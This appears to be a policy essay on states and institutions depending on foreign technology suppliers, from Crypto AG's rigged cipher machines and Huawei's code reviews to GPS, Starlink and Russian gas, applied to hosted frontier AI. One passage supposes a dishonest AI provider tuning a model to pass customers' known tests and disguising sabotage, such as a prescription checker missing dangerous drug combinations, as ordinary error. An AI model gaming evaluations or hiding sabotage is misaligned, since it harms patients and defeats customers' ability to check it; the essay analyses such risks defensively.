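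At least six governments, including those of Italy, Saudi Arabia and eventually Argentina, cancelled or suspended contracts in the 1990s after Bühler's story and other press reports, not after a successful test. The Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines, because they suspected the company of having ties to the West, and that suspicion protected them better than testing the machines protected anyone else.

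The earlier calculation, in which a provider behaves well to keep its customers, fails here. Crypto's owners wanted to keep their customers mainly to read their messages. At times in the 1980s, the company's machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The fear of losing customers therefore gave the owners a reason to hide the abuse better rather than stop it. By the mid-1990s, the company would have gone bankrupt without American money.

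### What Switzerland could and couldn't find out

Switzerland had better opportunities to investigate Crypto than any of the company's customers. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken the machines it exported. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in 1979 it advised them to obtain a suspect machine from abroad.

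A neighbouring country's machine became available only in 1982. A year later the signals office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It had found that the machine's circuits did not match the user manual, which could have been a sign of sabotage or just a bad manual. The office then concentrated on the machines that Switzerland itself used and had no staff left to investigate the exported ones.

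The police investigated again in 1994, after Bühler had gone to the press. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any tampering. They could trace its ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by German money. In 1997, at Crypto's request, the police sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive investigation. Crypto could presumably have shown this letter to nervous customers.

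Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto, but it told the police that it had no evidence of this. The agency would have seemed a good independent source, but it was learning to read the weak machines' messages itself and misled the investigation to protect that access. The GPDel concludes that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for the company's activities, because the intelligence service later got its information with American consent.

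As far as the GPDel could establish, Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss government. Swiss specialists could examine the machines and influence their design, and they found and repaired weaknesses in several types. But their success is hard for others to copy, because it was helped considerably by what Swiss intelligence had learned about the rigged machines.

The GPDel recommends that Switzerland buy encryption only from companies that develop and make it in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. Crypto AG would have met the first condition, and might have seemed to meet the second if its owners had hidden behind a Swiss foundation instead of one in Liechtenstein. Another Swiss manufacturer also sold the government insecure equipment. A local supplier is easier to examine, but the government still needs people who know how.

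The engineers who worked on the designs had the best chance of finding the weaknesses. Mengia Caflisch and Jürg Spörndli tested one machine and became convinced they could break its code with only 100 characters of encrypted text and the original message. Caflisch later designed a strong algorithm, and the company built 50 machines containing it before managers noticed. It sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

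A dishonest AI provider could also tune its product to pass the tests that customers are known to use. It could blame an accident even more easily, because honest providers' models make mistakes all the time. If the hospital's prescription checker missed a dangerous combination, nobody would assume sabotage. Crypto's two versions show why it is useful to compare what different customers receive. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can at least check that its file matches everyone else's, a comparison that Crypto's customers never arranged.

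In other ways the hospital is worse off than Crypto's customers were. A Crypto machine had a fixed design, and a skilled mathematician who studied the design could find the flaw. Nobody can find a model's flaws this way by reading its weights. Those customers also kept their machines for years, whereas a provider may replace a hosted model before the hospital finishes testing it.

### Reading Huawei's source code

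Britain got a much closer look at the design of the technology it was worried about. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, near Oxford, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined the Huawei products in British networks and had access to their source code.

Huawei owned the centre, but the government had strong protections against interference. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could choose which products they examined. From 2014, the head of Britain's cyber security agency chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year and had no major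 concerns.

At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, and that year it completed 39 evaluations of individual products and three of whole network designs. It aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. Its staff had years to learn how the company worked, and there were far more of them than METR has at Anthropic.

The Oversight Board's conclusions became less favourable as the examiners learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security from Huawei's involvement. In 2018 it offered "only limited assurance" of this, and in 2019 it repeated that judgement and found no material progress on the problems it had raised. The 2016 report alone would have reassured a customer, though many of the bad engineering habits probably existed by then.

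The 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). For example, Huawei did not adequately control the software components from other companies that it built into its products, and some of them would soon stop receiving long-term support. If a company doesn't know where it has used a component, it can't be sure it has fixed every copy when someone finds a security flaw.

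### Which code was the equipment running?

Telecoms equipment runs a binary, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Even a perfect review of the source code would not have been enough, because the examiners also needed to know that the binary in a British network came from the code they had read.

Examiners can check software by compiling the source code again and comparing the results. But two builds from identical code can differ for innocent reasons, such as when the compiler records the time or uses a different version of a component. If Huawei's build process didn't reliably produce the same binary each time, examiners who found a difference could not easily tell whether it was innocent or a hidden function someone had added.

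The NCSC therefore wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have "repeatable builds", according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. With a repeatable build, the same code always produces the same binary, so any difference between binaries needs to be explained. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded progress on this, more than ten years after HCSEC opened.

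Attestation could solve part of the problem, since a chip can sign a statement identifying the binary it is running. But somebody would still have to show that this binary was built from the code the examiners had read.

"Limited assurance" described how much the examiners could vouch for and was not an accusation of espionage. The board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) claimed that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but that doesn't follow, because the board's opinion covered only the cause of the defects it knew of. The examiners could not fully match the code to the equipment, so they could not rule out a backdoor. An attacker might not have needed one, because ordinary programming mistakes can also let intruders in.

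### Why Britain removed the equipment anyway

The board's findings did not by themselves lead to a ban. In January 2020 the government still allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G, the newest mobile networks, but excluded it from their most sensitive parts. In July, however, it told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay the new networks by two to three years.

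The official reason was that the United States had tightened its export controls in May 2020 to stop Huawei from getting chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar parts, and was no longer confident that the risk could be managed. The examiners had not caught Huawei spying, but the equipment they had spent years learning about was going to change. The government was also under pressure from the Trump administration and from rebels in its own party, so it is hard to know how much the technical advice mattered.

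In its next report, later in 2020, the board found limited progress on Huawei's defects but still considered the risks manageable, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. The centre's independence also came under strain when uncertainty about a new telecoms law led to a contractual problem that in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. The Oversight Board objected. Its 2021 report was the last to be published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had shelved publication.

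An evaluation centre for AI could usefully examine engineering habits too. Its staff could ask whether the provider knows which version of a model answered a request and who changed a filter, and whether it tests updates before release. A careless provider would do badly on these questions even if it had nothing to hide, and the staff wouldn't need to understand the model's weights to ask them.

They would struggle more with the pace of change. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5. At that rate, a centre that examined a model every two years would miss about seven versions between examinations. Examiners can also use source code to see roughly what changed between two versions of a program, but comparing a model's old and new weights won't show them which prescriptions it now gets wrong.

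### Watching searches of payment records

The European Union, by contrast, wanted to know what the American government was doing with records it had already obtained from SWIFT, the Belgian company that runs the payment-messaging network. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury had secretly demanded data from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorists' money. Chavez recounts that after this became public in 2006, allied governments won European oversight of each request.

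Europe's bargaining position improved when SWIFT reorganised its data centres so that messages within Europe stayed there. The US Treasury could then no longer get those messages simply by demanding them in the United States. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a first agreement on access, and a revised one took effect that August.

Under the agreement, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks the Treasury's requests before SWIFT sends any data. Before searching the data for a person, a Treasury analyst must have a reason to link that person to terrorism. Independent overseers, one of them appointed by the European Commission, can review searches as they happen or afterwards, ask the analyst to justify them, and block those that break the rules. American and European officials also periodically review the whole programme together.

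The overseers' power to block searches makes this much stronger than an ordinary audit, which finds a bad search only after somebody has read the results. But critics pointed out that SWIFT sends data in bulk, so the Treasury receives the records of many people with no connection to terrorism, even if the overseers later block a search. Europol's data-protection supervisors complained in 2011 that the first American requests were too general to check properly and that officials had given some of the explanation only orally. Europol also receives leads from the programme, so it has some interest in approving the requests.

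The agreement also can't protect data from an agency that gets it another way. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden alleged that the NSA had separate access to SWIFT's data. Overseers who watched every search at the Treasury would not have detected such access. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach and kept it in place.

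This is a more promising precedent than the Huawei centre for the hospital's worries about its patients' notes. An overseer at the AI provider could check each government demand and each time an employee opened a customer's records. A person can understand a search request without understanding a neural network, and a new model every three months would hardly affect the overseer's work.

But Europe could bargain because SWIFT is a European company, and once it moved its data to Europe, the Treasury had to ask for permission. An American AI provider that moved the hospital's notes to Lisbon would still be under American law, so Washington would have much less reason to accept a European overseer.

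### Kaspersky opens its code

In 2017 the American government ordered its agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. To reassure customers, Kaspersky announced a series of "transparency centres" where governments and business customers could examine its source code and updates. The first opened in Zurich in 2018. The company also moved some of its data processing to Switzerland.

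The Commerce Department still banned Kaspersky from selling its software to American customers in June 2024, though it let existing users keep receiving updates for about three more months. It was mainly concerned that Russia could compel the company to cooperate. Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and it needs constant updates to recognise new attacks. Someone who inspected the code in Zurich could not know what later updates would contain if Moscow gave the company an order.

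The centres arguably could not have succeeded, since a Russian company would remain Russian however open it became. American AI companies have the same problem. A foreign ministry could not learn from a model's published code, or even its weights, what orders the American government might give next year. It would do better to ask whether it could refuse the next update.

### Looking for the remote connection

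In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, investigated who could access its Chinese-made electric buses remotely. It tested a new bus from Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL in a mine, where the rock blocked other signals.

Ruter found that Yutong could connect to its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. The connection reached the systems that control the battery and power supply, so in theory the manufacturer could have stopped the bus. The older Dutch bus could not receive updates this way. The Chinese bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, but the test was not designed to determine whether it ever would.

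Ruter could take precautions without settling that question. It planned tougher security requirements for new buses and a way to hold incoming updates until someone had checked them. The buses could also run without the connection, but they would then lose remote updates and repairs.

The hospital could run a similar test on its AI agents. It could list every system that an agent can reach, then block the connections the agent doesn't need, so that a model that writes discharge letters can't also change a patient's prescription. That would limit the damage from a hostile provider, a bad update or an ordinary mistake, even if the hospital couldn't tell which had caused it. Unlike Ruter with its buses, however, the hospital can't keep using a hosted model after disconnecting it from its provider.

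## How did earlier dependents fare when a supplier could cut them off?

Oslo's buses could run without Yutong until one needed a repair that only Yutong could make. Dependents on other technologies have had much less time or much more, since a satellite signal can stop in a second and a reactor can run for months on the fuel already inside it. States usually coped better if they could last long enough to find another supplier and had started looking before the trouble began.

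### Deliberate errors in GPS

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's delay by the speed of light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a satellite clock error of 100 nanoseconds makes the distance wrong by about 30 metres. During the 1990s the US military, which runs GPS, deliberately put errors into the signal that civilians used. Civilian positions could be off by as much as 100 metres, while military receivers could remove the errors. The government gives national security as the reason in *Selective Availability*, its account of the practice.

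Users could measure this degradation by checking GPS positions against known locations. If a receiver fixed to a lighthouse gave a position 60 metres out to sea, its operators knew the size of the error and could broadcast a correction to nearby ships. The US Coast Guard ran a service of this kind, removing errors that another part of the US government had added. The hospital's nearest equivalent is to use old prescriptions with known answers, but the right answer to one prescription doesn't correct the next in the way that a GPS correction worked for every ship in the area.

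President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000. Anyone with an ordinary receiver could confirm the change, because accuracy improved to between 10 and 20 metres overnight. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to degrade the signals. The Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites* describes this as making the decision of 2000 permanent. It was a stronger commitment than the earlier policy, which a later president could have reversed, because the missing feature couldn't be added to a satellite in orbit. Foreign users still had to rely on the US government's account of what the satellites contained, and the first GPS III satellite didn't reach orbit until December 2018.

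The US government kept its promise in some difficult years. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it announced that it had not used the feature since May 2000 and still had no intention of using it. It reaffirmed the availability of civilian GPS in March 2003, as American troops were invading Iraq.

But according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), the US military was developing ways to block the GPS signal in particular regions. The old method, Selective Availability, added errors to the civilian signal worldwide, which gave foreigners some protection because Americans were affected too. *Inside Galileo*, a history by Hein, an engineer who worked on Europe's system for two decades, says Washington degraded the signal during the 1991 Gulf War. Most accounts say the opposite, that the military turned the errors off because it was short of its own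 receivers and its troops were using civilian ones. Regional denial would have spared it that problem. It also removed a reason for restraint, much as an AI provider that learned to sort users by nationality could more easily cut off only foreigners.

### Why Europe built Galileo anyway

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed a European satellite system while the deliberate errors in GPS signals were still in place, but its main complaint was that Europe would be guiding aircraft and ships with signals from a system it had no say in. The Commission also worried that the Americans might one day charge for GPS, when Europe would have no quick alternative, and that European companies would miss a large market. It had considered developing a system jointly with the United States if Europe got a full role in running it. The United States was willing to cooperate on technical matters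 but not to share control, mainly for military reasons.

When the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal in 2000, it removed one European grievance but not the main one, dependence on an American monopoly. Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002) reported that the Commission's transport department was still urging Europe to avoid that dependence in March 2002. Ministers approved Galileo that month. Hein thinks several of the official arguments used to persuade them were misconceived or greatly exaggerated, especially the economic forecasts, and that only two were sound: ending the GPS monopoly and getting Europe into an important industry.

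According to a student thesis by Guney, Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, sent a letter in 2001 demanding that Europe abandon Galileo. Much of the dispute was about radio frequencies. Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new American military signal, so the United States could not have jammed Galileo on a battlefield without also jamming its own signal. A 2004 agreement separated the signals. Europe therefore gained a system that the United States can't switch off but can still jam locally.

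The Commission had expected to pay between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion for Galileo. By 2009 the project was five years late and €2.25 billion over a later projection of €3.33 billion, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*. The European Court of Auditors judged the management inadequate in *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). French auditors later put the delay at 13 years, from a planned start in 2008 to expected completion in 2021. Press accounts of their findings put the cost at either $14.2 billion (GPS Daily's *European Satellite Project Over Budget 13 Years Late*) or $11 billion (ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*), both more than double the original $5 billion.

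Galileo opened to the public in 2016, 17 years after the European Commission proposed it. It had filled all its orbital slots by December 2025, according to ESA's *Galileo Launch History* (2025). Around that time, its encrypted service for governments, the part they would most want in a war, was still in a final security review, as Alta Grove's *Ariane 6 launches 2 Galileo navigation satellites* reported.

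Even so, Galileo gave Europe a good hedge. Modern phones use both Galileo and GPS, so losing one does little harm. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, phones kept working with GPS. Hein adds that an American colleague thanked him for Galileo because the competition had led to new improvements in GPS after a period of stagnation.

Britain did less well out of Galileo, and its experience shows that a country that hedges by sharing a project with its neighbours can be cut off by them. Britain had helped pay for the system, but after it voted to leave the EU it lost its part in the secure work and its automatic right to the encrypted signal. The British government considered building its own system, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020.

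Europe could also tolerate a 13-year delay, because a position fix was as useful in 2021 as in 2008. A frontier model that arrived 13 years late would have little practical use.

### Britain's borrowed missiles

Britain had already learned in 1962 that a friendly supplier can cancel a product for its own reasons. Two years earlier it had given up its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that British bombers could launch from a distance. The Americans would pay for development and Britain would fit its own warheads. But Skybolt failed its first five tests, and Washington, which had other missiles that did the job for less, decided to cancel it. Britain had no substitute, and without one its bombers would soon be too easy to shoot down.

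Many people in London suspected a plot to end Britain's nuclear force. President Kennedy asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. Neustadt found mostly misunderstanding, as each government had waited for the other to propose a solution. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, settled the matter at Nassau in the Bahamas that December by agreeing that the United States would sell Britain Polaris, a missile launched from submarines.

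Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had no contractual right to the American Polaris missile. He had leverage because his government might fall without it and the Americans wanted to keep their submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Britain's first Polaris submarine went on patrol in June 1968, five and a half years after the Nassau agreement to supply the missiles. France, which insisted on making its own missiles, sent its first missile submarine on patrol in January 1972.

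Trident replaced Polaris in the 1990s on much the same terms. Britain builds the submarines and makes the warheads, with some American components. It has title to 58 missiles, but its submarines collect them from a stock shared with the US Navy at Kings Bay, Georgia, and return them there for maintenance.

Britain's prime minister can order a launch without an American code or American permission. Britain assigned both Polaris and Trident to NATO but reserved the right to use them alone if it decided that its supreme national interests were at stake. In 2006 the House of Commons Defence Committee distinguished independence of operation, the freedom to fire, from independence of acquisition, the ability to make and maintain the weapons itself. Britain has the first but has given up the second. The Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry, estimated in 2014 that the British force would probably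 last for months rather than years if the United States withdrew all its help.

A few months of independence matter because a nuclear crisis might last a fortnight, and Washington could not disarm Britain in that time by withholding maintenance. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own chips can likewise carry on for some time without anybody's permission, but one that uses a hosted model has no independence of either kind.

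Britain can occasionally test-fire a missile to check for tampering, but its tests in 2016 and 2024 both failed, and two failures can't show whether the cause was bad luck, bad handling or sabotage. Sharing a stock of missiles with the US Navy probably protects Britain better, because an American saboteur would have to know which missiles a British submarine was about to collect or risk sabotaging the US Navy's own.

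### Is there a kill switch in the F-35?

In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sending weapons and intelligence to Ukraine, and politicians in several allied countries began to ask whether it could also disable their F-35 fighter aircraft. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that the aircraft had a kill switch, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

The denial didn't settle much, because Washington hardly needs a switch to weaken a buyer's fleet. The F-35 depends on American spare parts, software updates and regularly revised data files that help its sensors recognise enemy radars. An air force that lost these could still fly the next morning, but each month it would have fewer usable aircraft, and they would be worse at spotting new threats. The arrangement resembles the one for Trident but leaves most buyers less independent, since they can't write the data files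 themselves.

Canada ordered a review of its purchase of 88 F-35s. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, cited the unpredictability of American policy when asked about replacing the country's old F-16s with F-35s. But later that year Britain and Belgium announced plans to buy more. They already had the aircraft, trained crews and workshops, so changing suppliers would have cost them far more than it would cost Portugal.

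### Fuel for Tarapur

India depended on a supplier that changed its rules. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide enriched uranium for 30 years for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. In return, India agreed to use no other enriched fuel in them.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. It had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, not one that used American fuel, but Congress responded in 1978 by banning nuclear exports to any country that did not open all its nuclear sites to international inspectors. India refused. It argued, with some reason, that the United States was changing a fuel contract 15 years after signing it. President Carter got one more fuel shipment through in 1980, after the Senate voted by a margin of two not to block it. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France could supply the fuel instead.

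France later adopted the same inspection rule and also stopped supplying fuel, so India bought it from China and then from Russia. The reactors kept running throughout. India had time to negotiate with other suppliers because uranium is compact and stores well, a reactor needs new fuel only every year or so, and several countries could enrich uranium.

When India reached a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s, it obtained American support for a strategic reserve of fuel, large enough to guard against an interruption at any time in its reactors' lives. India had already seen one American promise of supply fail, so a second would have been worth little to it, but it could use fuel stockpiled at home whatever Congress did next.

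Other countries can turn to a shared stockpile. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. It received the uranium in late 2019, 13 years after an American charity offered the first $50 million. A member state can buy from the stockpile at the market price if it loses its supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. The agency's director general decides whether a country qualifies under rules fixed in advance, so the state that caused the cutoff has no veto.

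No country is known to have drawn on the fuel bank. It could still be useful as insurance, but there is little sign that governments have relied on it in their planning. Those that buy fuel abroad mostly protect themselves with long contracts, several suppliers and stocks of their own. The United Arab Emirates did promise not to enrich uranium, but it did so in 2009, a decade before the bank held any fuel.

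The bank's limits help to explain this. Its uranium would supply one large reactor for about three years, so it could not help many countries at once. The customer would also need a factory to turn the uranium into fuel rods of the right design. Only countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities qualify, so India, whose case did much to start the argument about fuel supply, would have been turned away.

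A shared AI reserve of tested open weights and spare chips would run short even sooner, because one order could cut off every member at once. Any shared reserve can run short when all its members need it at the same time.

### Who limited Starlink in Ukraine?

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within hours of a public request in February 2022, and the army came to depend on it for communications and drones. The company has also limited the service several times, but the evidence about those limits is uneven.

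In the best-known episode, according to Walter Isaacson's corrected account, the Ukrainians asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused. Isaacson's 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, had originally said that Musk stopped the attack by telling engineers to turn off coverage near the coast, but coverage there was already off. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later said that American sanctions also barred him from serving Crimea without the government's approval. If so, the home state had a part in the refusal too.

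A second episode would be more serious if true, but the evidence for it is weaker. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Musk had ordered a real cutoff in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to Reuters, soldiers in areas including Kherson lost their connections, and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, did publicly confirm another restriction in February 2023, saying the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink.

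Ukrainian soldiers who lost their Starlink connections in 2022 knew at once that something was wrong but could not tell whether the cause was Russian jamming, a fault, a coverage map that lagged behind the front line, or an order from SpaceX. Three years later, people with far more time to investigate still disagreed about the cause.

Ukraine's allies responded mainly by paying for Starlink. Musk had complained in October 2022 that SpaceX could not fund the service indefinitely, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for it. Poland has paid about $50 million a year for Ukrainian terminals. A paying customer has more influence than a recipient of charity, but the Pentagon's contract also made Ukraine more dependent on Washington. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk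 denied the report.

Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had no adequate alternative. Germany paid for some terminals from the European company Eutelsat, but Eutelsat's network has roughly 650 satellites, compared with Starlink's many thousands. The EU has commissioned its own network, IRIS², for about €10.6 billion, but doesn't expect full service until around 2030. In the meantime, Ukraine has kept other radio links for its most important work and accepted the risk of a cutoff for the rest.

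### Fifty years of Russian gas

Gas is one of the easiest products to inspect. A meter at the border measures how much arrives, and a laboratory can check its quality in minutes. Germany misjudged how Russia would later behave as a supplier, which inspecting the gas could not reveal.

Soviet gas first reached West Germany in 1973. Deliveries continued through the invasion of Afghanistan, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the annexation of Crimea, and German politicians and executives often cited this record as proof of reliability. By 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports.

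Germany's 49 years without a gas cutoff were weaker evidence of Russia's reliability than they seemed. Even if conditions had been the same every year, the record would be compatible with a yearly cutoff risk of 6 per cent, which gives about a 5 per cent chance of 49 years without one (0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). The record also included no year in which Russia was fighting a full-scale war against a country that Germany was arming. Other customers had fared worse. Russia cut off Ukraine in 2006 and 2009, and the second dispute left people in Bulgaria and Slovakia without heating in January.

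A more specific warning came in autumn 2021, when Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, left the gas store it controlled at Rehden, Germany's largest, almost empty. Germany had enough storage for about a quarter of a year's gas but had let its supplier decide how much of that storage to fill.

In June 2022 Gazprom cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany by more than half, and by early September it had stopped them. It blamed a turbine that had gone abroad for repair. Few people in Berlin believed this, but as with Khan's email and the terminals that stopped working in Kherson, the supplier had a technical explanation.

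Germany had always argued that Russia needed the money as much as Germany needed the gas. A cutoff was certain to be noticed, so by the earlier condition for restraint, Russia's restraint depended on how much business Germany could take elsewhere. That seemed to be very little, because Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. It opened its first that December, ten months after deciding to build one. The country got through the winter, and Russia lost its best customer. But European gas prices had briefly risen to more than ten times their normal level, and the German government set aside up to €200 billion to protect households and firms. A terminal built in 2015 would have cost a tiny fraction of that, and Russia would have known that Germany could buy gas elsewhere.

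### The cases side by side

The table also includes the three inspection cases (Crypto AG, Huawei and SWIFT). The times taken to get an alternative are only roughly comparable, because Europe built a complete system while India just had to find another seller.

| Case | What the dependent could inspect | What it could store | How fast a cutoff would bite | How long an alternative took | Who held the power |
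|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Accuracy, against known positions | Nothing | Seconds | 17 years to Galileo's first public service | US government |
| Polaris and Trident | Its own warheads and submarines; missiles mostly by firing them | Missiles on board | Months | Five and a half years from Skybolt to Polaris, also American | US government |
| F-35 | Little of the software | Aircraft and some parts | Weeks to months | Probably a decade or more for a new design | US government and the manufacturer |
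| Tarapur | The fuel | Fuel | Months or more | Four years from the American law to the French deal | US government |
| Starlink | Whether the connection works | Terminals, useless without the service | Seconds | Partial substitutes exist; the EU's own is due around 2030 | SpaceX and the US government |
| Russian gas | Quantity and quality | About a quarter of a year's use | Weeks to months | Ten months to the first import terminal | Gazprom and the Russian state |
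| Crypto AG | The machine and its output | Machines | Slowly; the harm was reading | Years, and some customers never changed | CIA and West German intelligence |
| Huawei | Source code, but not reliably the code in use | Installed equipment | Months to years | Britain allowed over seven years for removal | Huawei and China; the US, over its chips |
| SWIFT | The US Treasury's searches | Nothing useful | No cutoff; the harm was reading | About two years to move European messages | US Treasury |
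| Hosted frontier AI | Answers | Prompts, tests and an open-weight substitute | Minutes | Weeks to months for a substitute; years for a frontier model of one's own | The provider and the US government |

Frontier AI does badly in most columns of the table. Customers can lose a hosted model as fast as a Starlink connection, as the order of June 2026 showed, and the model's output can conceal as much as a Crypto machine's did. But customers who will accept a somewhat weaker model can find one much faster than Europe could launch satellites. They can download a free substitute that is a few months behind the original, an option no other dependent in the table had.

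### Is AI like oil?

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies that now sell "sovereign AI" with the British and American companies that ran the Middle East's oil industry in the twentieth century. The oil companies held concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land in return for royalties. Aramco, then American-owned, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as helping to build the nation. Yew and colleagues find much the same language in Nvidia's publicity.

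Foreign oil companies trained local people to operate equipment but kept most of the engineering and research elsewhere. When the host countries nationalised the industry, they owned the oil but still needed foreigners to extract it. Iran faced this problem early, in 1951, when it took over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's fields and refinery. The British technicians left, foreign buyers joined a boycott, and production almost stopped.

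A ministry buying a "sovereign" data centre should therefore ask whether its engineers are learning to build and change AI systems in general, or only to use one seller's tools. Nvidia, for example, publishes its NeMo software openly but charges at least $4,500 per chip per year to use it in production. At that minimum price, a centre with 64 chips would pay $288,000 a year, and its staff would know only Nvidia's way of doing things. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much technology a country absorbs rather than how much it consumes. Aramco now scores its suppliers on the training and research they do in Saudi Arabia.

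The analogy between oil companies and AI companies fails because the oil companies came to get a resource that lay in the host country, whereas AI companies say they are bringing one. Yew and colleagues acknowledge this difference but understate its importance. Saudi Arabia could eventually take control of its oil because the oil could not leave. If Portugal nationalised an American company's data centre, it would get a building full of chips that would soon be out of date, and no right to the next model. Data and electricity are the nearest things Portugal has to an oilfield, but a developer can get both in many other places.

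Oil can also be stored, whereas the hospital can't stockpile the answers it will need next month. Rich countries that import oil hold about 90 days' worth for emergencies, and they can buy from dozens of sellers whose product is nearly the same.

### Could a club own it?

Intelsat is a more hopeful precedent. The United States could have built the first global network of communications satellites alone, but in 1964 it joined its European allies, Canada, Japan and Australia in setting up an international organisation to own the network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes something similar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

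Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so even with all three the United States needed the support of at least one European government. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. If the other three sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not stop it. In practice, the members agreed unanimously on most things.

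The allies also got free access to the inventions and technical information, and could own the ground stations in their countries. The first satellite went up in 1965 and the network covered the world by 1969. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Forethought takes this as proof that a leading country will share control of an important technology if it sees an advantage in doing so. The United States mainly sought an advantage in the Cold War, by impressing developing countries and getting ahead of the Soviet Union.

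Portugal would be better off with a vote in such a body than without one, but Intelsat's members had an easier problem. They could tell whether their telephone calls were getting through, and they could encrypt messages against eavesdroppers because a satellite only relays a signal. An AI model has to read what it receives, so the hospital can't protect its notes that way, and a seat on the board would not tell it whether somebody had copied them.

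The armed forces also built separate satellites for their most sensitive traffic, so the United States could share Intelsat without sharing its best military communications. Forethought accepts that AGI would have much greater military importance, and suggests a small group of founding members with full access to the technology and a larger group with less. Portugal would probably be in the larger group. Forethought also notes that America needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, citing the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips and the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing them. These companies give Taiwan and the Netherlands bargaining power, but Portugal would have to rely on the Dutch to bargain for other countries as well as themselves.

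Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a later proposal, draws heavily on Intelsat. It argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and also makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The monopoly may be a sensible way to prevent a dangerous race, but it would leave dependents with no other supplier. They could not move any of their business elsewhere, so the commercial deterrent in the earlier condition for restraint would disappear. Members would have only their votes and whatever inspection rights they had negotiated at the start. Intelsat's history doesn't show whether votes alone would be enough, because its members began to use domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and undersea fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.
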